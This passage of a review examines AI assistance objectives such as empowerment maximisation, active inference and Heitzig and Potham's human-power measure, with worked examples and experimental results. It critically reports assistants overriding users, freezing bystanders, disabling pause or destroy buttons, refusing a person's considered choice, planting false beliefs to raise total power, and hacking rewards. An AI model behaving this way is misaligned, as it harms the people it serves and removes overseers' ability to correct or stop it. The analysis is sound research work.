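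The preferred outcomes in PUMA's score belong to the system. In health counselling they may match the patient's, but a shop could use the same method to model a customer's hesitation and choose the reply most likely to end in a sale. *Active Inference with People* (2026) likewise uses expected free energy to choose experiments on human participants, and the log preference acts as a reward for the experiment's outcome.

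PUMA's formula also replaces information gain with the uncertainty that remains about the user's *next* state. The system can lower this uncertainty by learning about the user, or by choosing replies that make the user more predictable. A reply that pushed an undecided patient firmly towards one decision would score well on this term, whichever decision it was.

### Studies with human partners

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence from real users, although its method doesn't use active inference. A person shares control of a robot with a program that tracks her goal using a particle filter, a set of weighted guesses that it updates with new evidence. The method reduced the time people spent steering the robot themselves. Of 12 participants, 11 preferred it to two other forms of assistance and to steering without help. Participants complained that one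 alternative often resisted their inputs and that another kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal. The sample is small, but these complaints suggest that help based on a wrong belief about the goal can be worse than no help.

Another robot chooses actions that make its partner's goal easier to infer. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), the robot does the jobs that would help with many possible goals, leaving the person those that help with only a few. In the kitchen, it would boil the water, which both tea and coffee need, and watch whether she reaches for the tea bags or the coffee beans. It learns her goal without interrupting her, but does so by steering what she does next.

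Neither method needs expected free energy. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) applies the framework to language-model agents that ask for missing information. It acknowledges that reinforcement learning can include information bonuses too, and recommends active inference as a compact language for designing such systems. The evidence supports this modest claim better than it would support a claim of superior performance.

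### Preferences written in words

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes replacing the numerical tables of an active inference agent with natural language. The agent's owner could then read and correct its preferences. A language model would write hypotheses about what the agent should observe, describe what its actions do, and compare plans by their information gain and how well they fit the stated preferences. Agents would form a hierarchy in which each receives its preferences from the one above, with human values at the top.

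This would make it easier to change a goal. The owner could say that the glasses belong on the table when she has guests, and nobody would have to decide whether that means 0.60 or 0.65. But if people write the preferences and the agents only pass them down, the human goal enters the same way as in the first tea robot. The agents would ask the owner what she meant only if they also treated her meaning as something to infer.

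Readable preferences are also only useful if the agent acts on them. A language model can write "avoid breaking glasses" and then choose a plan for other reasons. Wen suggests a check in which the model interprets the free energy in two mathematically equivalent ways and revises its analysis until the interpretations agree. Since the same model produces both interpretations, they could agree and still be wrong.

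Wen proposes experiments but reports none. The planned benchmark is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Success would indicate that the architecture can reason. But each puzzle has a fixed correct answer, so the benchmark wouldn't test whether the agents follow a person whose wishes are unclear or change.

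## Does increasing a human's influence on the future help them reach their goals?

A robot can avoid guessing what a person wants by giving her more control over what happens next. One way is to maximise her empowerment, which is the most information that her actions, rather than the robot's, can carry about later states. Suppose a trolley in the hallway cuts the dish robot's owner off from four of the eight rooms in her house. Moving the trolley raises her empowerment from 2 bits to 3, so the robot moves it without forming any belief about where she is going.

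Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani developed this idea in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). The person's empowerment replaces Asimov's ban on harming people, since someone who is injured or locked in can do less. The robot's own empowerment replaces self-preservation, and the influence of the person's actions on the robot replaces obedience. The proposal was conceptual. It covers only harms that reduce what someone can do, so a robot that caused a person pain without limiting her movements would break Asimov's law but might not lower her empowerment.

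### Counting where a person could end up

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), tested the idea with real users. Their assistant maximises

task reward + c × the person's empowerment,

where the task reward covers anything that doesn't depend on her particular goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c is a weight.

To estimate a human's empowerment, the assistant simulates random actions for a fixed number of steps and measures how varied the end states are. In a small grid, it runs 1,000 simulations and takes the logarithm of the number of different end states. In a continuous world, almost every end state is different, so it uses the variance of the final positions instead.

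The variance is quick to compute but can rank situations wrongly. Someone who can reach two spots 10 metres apart has a higher variance than someone who can reach four spots in a row, each a metre from the next (25 against 1.25), but less empowerment (1 bit against 2). A lift that stops at a random floor also produces a high variance, although its passenger can't choose the floor. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes equal noise everywhere.

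In their grid test, blocks surround a simulated person who is too weak to move them. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see her goal. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that infer the goal from her movements. These are the results when she started in the centre of the grid:

| Assistant | Success | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
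| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximises the variance of her final positions | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference was faster when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. It failed when the assistant put a block on top of the human's true goal. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither of them moved again. This is a weakness of that inference method more than of assistance games, because an assistant that planned over its beliefs could treat her waiting as evidence.

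In the user study, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played with a copilot, a program that could change their commands but couldn't see the flags. They played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the empowerment bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it.

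Both copilots also received the game's reward for landing at the flags. The study therefore shows that a small empowerment bonus can improve a reward maximiser, not that empowerment can replace reward. Participants said the copilot with the bonus made the craft more stable but left them less control of the side thrusters. When Du and colleagues set c too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

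### Influence under the person's actual behaviour

Random simulations give the same credit for a room the owner loves as for a cupboard she never opens. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use *effective empowerment* instead, which measures influence under the person's actual behaviour. If s_t is the state at time t, a_t her action, and s⁺ a randomly chosen later state, it is

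E[Σ γᵗ I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)],

where I is the mutual information. The discount factor γ also determines how far ahead s⁺ lies, about ten steps on average when γ = 0.9. The sum gives the robot a reason to act now so that her actions will matter later.

Suppose the owner stands at a junction and steps left or right equally often. If she steps left, she is later in the kitchen 90% of the time and in the bedroom 10% of the time. If she steps right, the probabilities are reversed. Her step carries 0.368 nats of information about where she will be. If the trolley blocks the way to the bedroom, she ends up in the kitchen whichever way she steps, and her step carries no information about where she will be.

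The robot can't calculate these probabilities exactly in a complex environment, so it learns three representations, each a list of numbers produced by a neural network:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) describes the current state together with the robot's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, a_R) describes the same situation without the person's action.
- ψ(g) describes a possible future state g.

The inner product of two lists, the sum of the products of their matching entries, scores how well a present fits a future. One contrastive loss trains φ and ψ together, and another trains φ′ and ψ. Both losses use InfoNCE's multiple-choice test in two directions, so the network must pick the future that followed each recorded present and the present that preceded each future.

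With enough training, and apart from constants that don't affect which behaviour is best, the scores become

φ(s, a_R, a_H)ᵀψ(g) = ln [P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g)]

φ′(s, a_R)ᵀψ(g) = ln [P(g | s, a_R) / P(g)].

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels P(g) and gives the robot's reward:

r = (φ − φ′)ᵀψ(g) = ln [P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g | s, a_R)].

The reward is positive when the person's action made the future that followed more likely. If the owner steps left and is later in the kitchen, the robot gets ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588. If she ends up in the bedroom, it gets ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609. The average reward is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368, which is the mutual information. With the trolley in the way, her step doesn't change the probability of either room and the reward is 0, so the robot learns to move the trolley.

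A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, then maximises this reward. The robot still maximises reward, but its reward comes from statistics of the person's behaviour instead of her preferences.

If the owner always steps left out of habit, her step carries no information, so the robot gains nothing by moving the trolley. The objective works better if her destination changes from day to day for reasons the robot can't see. An estimate based on random actions avoids this problem, but it has to count the cupboard.

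### What the theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment and how well the person does. Assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, with the value of each action multiplied by β, so that a higher β means fewer mistakes. Let J be her reward averaged over all the goals she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a long enough horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × J.

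The proof has two main steps. First, over a long horizon, the human's actions give no more information about the future than about her goal. Second, if her actions give a lot of information about her goal, some of them must be worth much more to her than others, which is possible only if she can obtain some reward. If she got no reward whatever she did, she would act at random, and her actions would reveal nothing about her goal.

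The theorem only gives a minimum for J, her average reward. If β = e, J is at least the square root of her effective empowerment, so an effective empowerment of 0.09 nats guarantees an average reward of at least 0.3. An assistant that raises her effective empowerment to 0.16 nats raises this minimum to 0.4, but her actual average reward could still fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The minimum is also lower for more rational people, and doubling β halves it.

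Further assumptions limit the result. The person's possible goals must be uniformly distributed, so she is as likely to want the glasses in the oven as in the cupboard. Every state must also be reachable. The proof uses this to argue that her starting state eventually stops mattering, which isn't true once she has broken a glass.

The third assumption, the long horizon, changes what the formula measures. In the proof, the direct effects of any single action fade, and the only remaining link between her current action and where she ends up is her goal, which influences both. Effective empowerment then no longer measures her control over the future in the ordinary sense, so the theorem provides little support for the shorter horizons used in practice.

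### Cooking with a simulated partner

Myers and colleagues first repeated the test with the boxed-in person. With two blocks, their method learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did about as well. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

They then used Overcooked, a game in which two players carry ingredients to a pot and serve the dishes. A program that imitates human play took the part of the person. The reward-inference assistant estimated the partner's reward from behaviour and tried to maximise it. The table shows the average score in three kitchens:

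| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment beat the random helper by 21%, 40% and 32% in the three kitchens. Its wins over AvE and reward inference are less informative, because the random helper also beat AvE in every kitchen and at least roughly matched reward inference. Reward inference did worse than random in the Cramped Room, so beating it doesn't show that inferring rewards is a bad idea. AssistanceZero, which predicts its partner's goal, helped real people in a building game with far more possible goals, but nobody has compared it with effective empowerment on the same task.

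Myers and colleagues describe an assistant that is appealingly deferential. In the Coordination Ring, it waits for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then adds another, even though a second pot is nearly full and finishing that one might get a dish out sooner.

No real people took part in the experiments. The assistant has to learn by trial and error with its partner, and it has to observe every action the partner takes. Myers and colleagues also warn that an agent able to restrict its own observations might hack the reward.

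### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

Programmers often accept a long suggestion from an AI coding assistant and then spend time fixing the part that was based on a wrong assumption. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the rest to the user.

The Empower method cuts each finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the text after the cut is. It then trains the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose −log₂ probability is below a threshold η. With η = 0.32, for example, the continuation's probability has to stay above 2^−0.32 = 0.80. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the first three have a combined probability of 0.84 and the fourth lowers it to 0.25, so the assistant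 learns to stop after three.

Empower is only loosely connected to empowerment. The information that a person's next piece of text carries about the rest of the program can't exceed the entropy of that piece, so predictable text gives her little influence and she loses little by letting the assistant write it. But unpredictable text isn't always important. Whether she names a variable "total" or "result" may be hard to predict and affects every later line that uses it, but doesn't change what the program does. Empower also uses ordinary supervised training on likely text, without ever estimating the mutual information itself.

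Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with two large language models playing the programmer and three smaller ones as assistants. In all six combinations, the programmer solved more problems with Empower than with any other assistant. The improvement over the best alternative ranged from 10% to 151%. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192%, but that figure matches only one pairing of assistant and baseline in the results. No baseline had the simulated programmer working alone, so the results allow a ranking of the assistants but don't show whether any of them helped. A language model also wrote the training programs, so the assistant learned what was predictable for a language model.

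In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more than an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text).

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

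People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less, although they still rejected more than 90% of its suggestions. The study doesn't show whether empowerment was the reason, because it included no other assistant that made equally few and short suggestions. The study also used η = 4, which lets the assistant continue until the combined probability falls below 1/16. In the example above, the assistant would continue past the fourth piece, even though the programmer had only a 30% chance of choosing the same text there.

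### Gestures and written principles

Mutual information can also measure whether a machine responds to what a person tells it. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) trained interfaces to turn raw signals, such as hand gestures on a webcam, into commands. The training maximised the mutual information between the user's signals and the changes that followed, on the assumption that people give less noisy commands when an interface is intuitive. It used no data on what the signals meant or what the user was trying to do. Twelve participants used the method to control a cursor with a distorted mouse, and one expert played Lunar Lander with hand gestures after less than half an hour of training.

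SAMI, which Fränken and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a similar criterion to language models. It increases the mutual information between a set of written principles and the model's answers to a given question. For example, one set might call for short answers and another for detailed ones. The model writes an answer under each set, and training makes each answer more probable under its own principles and less probable under the other set, without anyone having to rate the answers. When another language model judged the results, a trained 7-billion-parameter model beat the original between 66% and 77% of the time on dialogue and summarising. A larger model also improved, including on principles it hadn't seen in training.

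As with the labels in skill discovery, the information would be the same if the machine swapped the meanings, for example by writing long answers when asked for short ones and vice versa. SAMI avoids this because it starts from a model that already understands roughly what the principles mean. The interface relies on the user finding reversed controls confusing at first. But people can learn to use reversed controls, and the criterion then gives no reason to correct the controls.

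### Other people in the house

An assistant that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander whom the assistant isn't trying to help to the grid. The user and the bystander don't compete, and can even stand on the same goal square. Yet in one layout, assistants trained on any of four measures of the user's influence or choice pushed a box into a hallway and cut the bystander off.

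In a later version of the paper, the researchers generated 400 random layouts. They counted the bystander as disempowered if an assistant left them with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would. They also tested an assistant that worked towards the user's goal.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered by empowerment maximiser | Bystander disempowered by goal-directed assistant |
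|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The harm is therefore not specific to empowerment, and the goal-directed assistant caused significantly more of it once it could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant froze the bystander to stop them interfering with the user. The empowerment maximiser had less reason to do so, because its estimate already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Sometimes an assistant harmed the bystander by doing nothing, leaving them trapped in a corner where the user never needed to go. Every layout starts with the user hemmed in, so these percentages don't measure how often the problem would occur in a real home.

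One remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Suppose one position for the trolley lets the owner reach eight rooms and her guest one, and another lets each of them reach four. The first gives them 3 + 0 = 3 bits and the second gives 2 + 2 = 4, so the robot chooses the second and the owner loses half her rooms. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested the joint objective in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, while the user's reward fell significantly. The two people's empowerment also need not be weighted equally. Myers and colleagues point out that reversing the sign would produce an agent that minimises someone's empowerment, which a government could use against its opponents.

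### Options a person wants to give up

Many goals require a person to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who want a child, which would leave them with far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. If they could visit eight places before and two afterwards, their empowerment over holidays would fall from 3 bits to 1. An assistant that maximised this empowerment would have a reason to discourage them from having a child.

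How much influence a couple loses by having a child depends on what the assistant's model includes. If the state includes only the couple's location, having a child reduces their influence with almost no offsetting gain. If it also includes the child's life, which the parents' actions will affect for decades, their influence on the future might increase. The designer has to choose what the state includes, and that choice partly determines whether the assistant favours having children.

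A longer horizon helps with some commitments. A student who spends three years on a degree has fewer options now and more later, so an assistant that looks ten years ahead would support her. But Zhao points out, in an online discussion of human empowerment, that money gives a person options for as long as she keeps it, so an assistant with a long horizon would always prefer her to save and never to spend. An assistant with a short horizon would neglect her later options, and any fixed cut-off causes odd behaviour near the cut-off.

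No time horizon helps if the person wants a commitment that limits their options. Zhao's examples include tourists who board a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. A harder case is someone who has chosen assisted dying, which is legal in several countries and ends all of a person's options. The copilot that hovers instead of landing is a mild version of the same problem, since landing is the purpose of the game but ends the craft's freedom to move. Zhao concludes that human empowerment could be useful for alignment but isn't safe to maximise.

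That conclusion fits the Lunar Lander results, in which a weight of 0.001 helped and a much larger one prevented landings. It also suggests combining empowerment with goal inference. Du and colleagues observe that an empowerment maximiser would have freed the simulated person whose goal lay under a block. An assistant that understood that the pilot wanted to land would stop hovering. Zhao considers an assistant that protects a person's options until she commits to one and then helps her pursue it, but doubts that it would avoid the usual difficulties. To know when to switch, the assistant has to infer from her behaviour that she has committed, and empowerment was supposed to make that inference unnecessary. If it mistakes a passing wish for a commitment, it may help her give up something she wanted to keep.

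## Can an agent protect the human's ability to reach any goal without guessing which?

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment gives her influence over anything it can, including things she would never want to change. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes counting the goals she could attain instead. The assistant needs a model of the world, a list of goals she might have, and a model of how she would behave if she had each one. It never forms a belief about which goal she has. The objective first appeared in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), and the 2026 paper derives most of its formulas from axioms.

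### One person's power

A goal here is a set of states, such as all the states in which the dish robot's owner is in the kitchen. Her *goal-attainment capability*, C, is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the game has ended without it. Otherwise,

C(now) = γ_h × E[C(next state)],

where the discount factor γ_h is slightly below 1. The average assumes that she pursues this goal, that other people behave as the model predicts, and that the robot follows its own policy. C is therefore a discounted probability of success. If she needs two steps to reach the kitchen and succeeds 90% of the time, and γ_h = 0.99, her capability is 0.99² × 0.9 = 0.88. The axioms for C allow more complicated formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say that they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

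Her *individual power*, in bits, combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

The axioms largely determine this formula:

| Part of the formula | Axioms behind it |
|---|---|
| A sum over goals | The names of goals don't matter. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher. Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. |
| Capability raised to a power | Discounting every capability by the same factor never changes which situation ranks higher. |
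| ζ greater than 1 | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. |
| The logarithm | Power adds up across two games that don't affect each other. |

Suppose one drinks machine has a button for tea and a button for coffee. Another has one button that gives tea or coffee at random and one that gives juice or milk at random. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the first machine gives its user log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. The second gives her whichever of the four drinks she wants half the time, so her power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Her empowerment is 1 bit with either machine, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to replace the unreliable one.

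The axioms require only that ζ exceed 1, but Heitzig and Potham use a symmetry argument for ζ = 2. A person who can choose any of eight floors has 3 bits of power. If the lift instead stops at one of the eight at random, ζ = 2 gives her log₂(8 × (1/8)²) = −3 bits. This argument is awkward because another of their axioms requires every state, including the current one, to belong to some goal. That goal is already attained, so her power could never be negative.

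### Everyone's power, now and later

The robot combines the power of all the people it affects into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum is over people and ξ is positive. Someone with a lot of power adds almost nothing to the sum, so the robot gains most by helping those who have least. This form follows from three main requirements. Adding an all-powerful person must not change P, discounting everyone's capabilities equally must not change any ranking, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must increase P.

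In the hallway trolley example, one position gives the owner 3 bits and her guest 0, and the other gives each of them 2. With ξ = 1, P is −0.17 for the first position and 1 for the second. Even if the first position gave the owner access to infinitely many rooms, P would rise only to 0, so the robot would still choose the second.

This protection weakens as the number of people grows. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person can justify taking away someone's last choice between two options. But if two other people also start with two options each, the robot will take away that person's choice if doing so gives each of the others more than four. To rule out such trades when a million others could benefit, the designer would need a ξ of about 20.

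The robot then combines P over time and over uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^t × 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ],

where P_t is the value of P after t steps and γ_r is the robot's discount factor. A positive η favours steady power. With η = 1 and no discounting, having 2 bits in each of two steps gives a sum of 0.5, while having 1 bit and then 3 gives 0.625, and a lower sum is better. A positive ρ makes the robot averse to uncertainty. The axioms for time and uncertainty also allow plain averages and formulas that favour uneven power or risk. Heitzig and Potham exclude these because of how they want the robot to behave.

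The sum stops when the game ends, which could be dangerous. With η = ρ = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, a single person who keeps 1 bit of power for 100 steps gives a sum of 31.7. If the game ended immediately and left her with 0 bits, the sum would be only 1. Because the robot tries to minimise this sum, a designer who modelled a fatal accident as the end of the game would give the robot a reason to cause one. To avoid this, the designer has to model the accident as leading to a state from which the game continues, as one of Heitzig and Potham's examples does for the robot's own destruction.

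Finally, the robot chooses its action by a softmax over L, with β_r as the precision. At β_r = 5, an action that yields one more bit of long-term power is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because their formulas will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a maximiser might sacrifice those. But soft maximisation gives every available action some probability. The 2025 paper points out that a robot with access to a switch that destroys the world would have some chance of flipping it.

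### What the robot would do

In one of the small games Heitzig and Potham analyse, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who makes mistakes. If she is Boltzmann-rational with parameter β_h, it offers about (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible. With β_h = 3 and ζ = 2, the formula gives 19 options, from which she picks the one she wants only 53% of the time. With five options she would succeed 83% of the time, but her power would be 1.80 bits instead of 2.40. Heitzig and Potham say the robot avoids overwhelming people, but a person who gets the wrong option nearly half the time might still feel overwhelmed. With a higher ζ, the robot would offer fewer options.

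The robot also makes commitments. Suppose it is about to put the glasses in the cupboard or on the table. If it decides for the owner, she can attain only one of the two goals, so her power is 0 bits. If it offers two unlabelled buttons, she has to guess, and her power is log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, she has 1 bit, provided she never makes a mistake. Heitzig and Potham prove that committing in advance is never worse for the robot when there is one perfectly rational person. But if she presses the wrong button more than 29% of the time, even labelled buttons give her less than 0 bits, so an objective meant to protect her choices gives the robot a reason to decide for her.

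Suppose the owner gives the wrong order or the wrong confirmation 10% of the time, and γ_h = 0.99. Her capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately and 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once. Asking twice lowers it to 0.958 because of the added delay, so the robot asks once. In the 2025 paper it asked twice, because the formula left out the delay from the final, successful round. This calculation assumes that the robot considers only her present power.

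*Corrigibility* means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Heitzig and Potham derive a limited form of it in a game where the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Suppose a person can achieve the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. A working pause button adds one more, since pausing the robot is also a possible goal. With γ_r = 0.99, the robot enables the pause button if it expects her to pause it less than about one-eleventh of the time. It disables the destroy button unless she is very unlikely to press it, because destroying the robot would end its help permanently.

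With ξ = η = 1, the same formulas imply that a more useful robot is harder to pause. If the robot raised her total from 90 goals to 1,000, it would enable the pause button only if it expected her to pause it less than about 0.01% of the time. If the designer left pausing off the list of goals, the robot would disable the button no matter how rarely she might use it. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot defers because the person may know better than it does whether its plan is good.

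The 2025 paper also considers a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. If she can otherwise attain the equivalent of 100 goals, a robot with γ_r = 0.99 lets her have the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below about one in a million. This limit would protect someone who might act on impulse. But the robot would also refuse someone who had thought carefully about ending her life, so the problem Zhao raised for empowerment remains.

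The robot may also deceive people. In a game from the same paper, two people each succeed 75% of the time if both cooperate, but each cooperates only when they expect the other to defect. If they predict each other correctly, one defects and always succeeds, while the other succeeds a third of the time. The robot therefore makes both falsely expect defection, so both cooperate and the worse-off person's chance of success rises from a third to 75%. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for creating false beliefs, but they say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total power.

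The only simulation used a small grid world in which a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. The robot counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions without any information about her goal. However, the experiment had no baseline, and an assistant that only counted reachable squares would also have had a reason to open the door.

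### How power relates to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, connect individual power to empowerment through *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's hidden goal and the events that follow. If she has one of four equally likely goals, and an observer can always tell from the events which one she pursued, goal revelation is 2 bits. If she would behave the same way whatever her goal, it is 0. If a hundred possible goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, it is at most 1 bit.

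They prove the following chain:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

*Directed information* measures how much a person's actions influence events over time. At each step, it counts only how much her actions so far help predict the next event, beyond what earlier events predict. Ordinary mutual information also counts the influence of events on her actions. For example, a person's remarks about the weather carry information about it without affecting it.

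Empowerment in this chain is the maximum directed information that the human could produce by any way of acting, so it is at least as large as the amount her actual behaviour produces. Goal revelation can't exceed directed information because her goal affects events only through her actions.

The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses that whichever goal she attained is the one she wanted. Suppose there are N equally likely goals and she can attain at most one of them. The observer is then wrong with a probability of at most p = 1 − 2^I/N. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain when such guesses are usually right, and it gives

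goal revelation ≥ log₂ N − h(p) − p log₂(N − 1),

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If p is no better than random guessing, the floor is 0. With two goals that she attains 90% of the time, and ζ = 1, p is 0.1 and the floor is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

Raising individual power therefore raises the minimum amount that events reveal about her goal. The reverse doesn't hold, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a counterexample for each of the other measures.

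### Seven useless switches

Suppose the owner wants to reach one of four rooms and has three steps to get there. The robot can make either the doors or a board of seven switches respond to her, but not both. None of her possible goals involves the switches.

With the board, she can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each of the three steps. That gives 8³ = 512 possible sequences of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the doors, she can enter one of the four rooms at any step, or never enter one. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits.

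| What responds to her | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining her goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| The doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

An assistant that maximised her empowerment would choose the board and leave her unable to reach any room. More switches or more steps would widen the gap without limit. People rarely face such a choice in real homes, but real homes contain many details that people could influence and don't care about.

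### An interface that swaps two goals

Suppose a machine gives its user the drink she wants, tea or coffee, 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it breaks down in the same way whichever she wanted. Events reveal her goal completely 90% of the time and not at all otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

If someone rewires the machine to serve tea when she wants coffee and vice versa, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, since an observer who knows about the swap can work out what she wanted. But her chance of getting it falls from 90% to zero, and the floor from 0.531 bits to 0. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would rate the two machines equally.

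The counterexample assumes the user behaves the same way after the swap. A real user would probably learn to press the other button, which would restore her capability. A swap would do more harm if she had only one chance or couldn't see the result.

### How often the measures agree

To compare the measures where nobody had designed a trap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person chose one of eight actions, each of which could lead to any of five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and she always took the action most likely to achieve hers.

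The chain held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem guarantees. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Empowerment and goal revelation chose the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%.

This agreement is stronger than the coin flip to which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it, because two unrelated measures choosing among 50 states would agree only about 2% of the time. Even when the measures disagreed, their choices were usually close. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But the environments favoured agreement, because they contained no useless switches and no swapped goals. The agreement also weakened as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

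Goal revelation might be more useful for checking a deployed system than for training one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another lower bound on it, which needs only two figures from records of use: how often people attain the goal they pursue, and how many of the listed goals an interaction satisfies on average. Suppose the list has eight goals, people succeed 90% of the time, and each interaction satisfies two goals. A goal picked at random would then be satisfied 25% of the time, and the bound is the KL divergence between a 90% and a 25% chance, about 1.37 bits. A fall in the bound could mean that people are losing control. But someone has to record what each person was trying to do, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that rewarding a system for the bound would corrupt the measurement. The bound can also be positive when people always fail, so whoever monitors it should check the success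 rate too.

### The list, the model of the person and the computation

Individual power excludes useless influence only if the designer leaves it off the list of goals. In the example with the switches, the owner can produce 64 different patterns in three steps, counting the one she starts with. If the designer listed each pattern as a separate goal, the board would give her 6 bits of individual power. The doors would give her only log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, from the four rooms and the starting pattern. The robot would then choose the board, as an empowerment maximiser would.

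Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the result if it divides some goals more finely than others. They suggest making every possible state a goal. This removes the need for a separate list, and it also reduces the computation if the world's states branch like a tree. But the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states, and in the example the switch patterns come back.

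Errors in the robot's model of the person also matter. If the robot believes that β_h is 5 when it is 3, it offers her 147 options instead of 19, and she picks the right one 12% of the time. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, and with it "wishful thinking" about what people can do. The chain of bounds also describes the modelled person, so it applies to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

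The robot must also calculate a capability for every person, goal and state. These capabilities depend on the robot's future behaviour, which itself depends on the capabilities. The robot can work backwards from the end if the world never returns to an earlier state. Otherwise, the equations may have several solutions, and Heitzig and Potham aren't certain that their learning method converges. The 2025 paper describes a version with neural networks that samples goals instead of going through them all, but its experiment used only tables. A list of goals as long as the one in AssistanceZero's building game would make sampling unavoidable.

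Heitzig and Potham think that managing human power might be a safer basis for AI than maximising an external reward, and they call for independent red-teaming to look for ways the approach fails. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself, and they note that a robot maximising individual power can exploit the choice of its goal list.

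Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise with assistance games, in which the robot starts with equal weights on all the goals and adjusts them as it watches the person. It would mostly protect her options if it learned slowly, and act more like an ordinary assistant if it learned quickly. The weights could make most of the switch patterns irrelevant, but the robot would then be guessing her goal.
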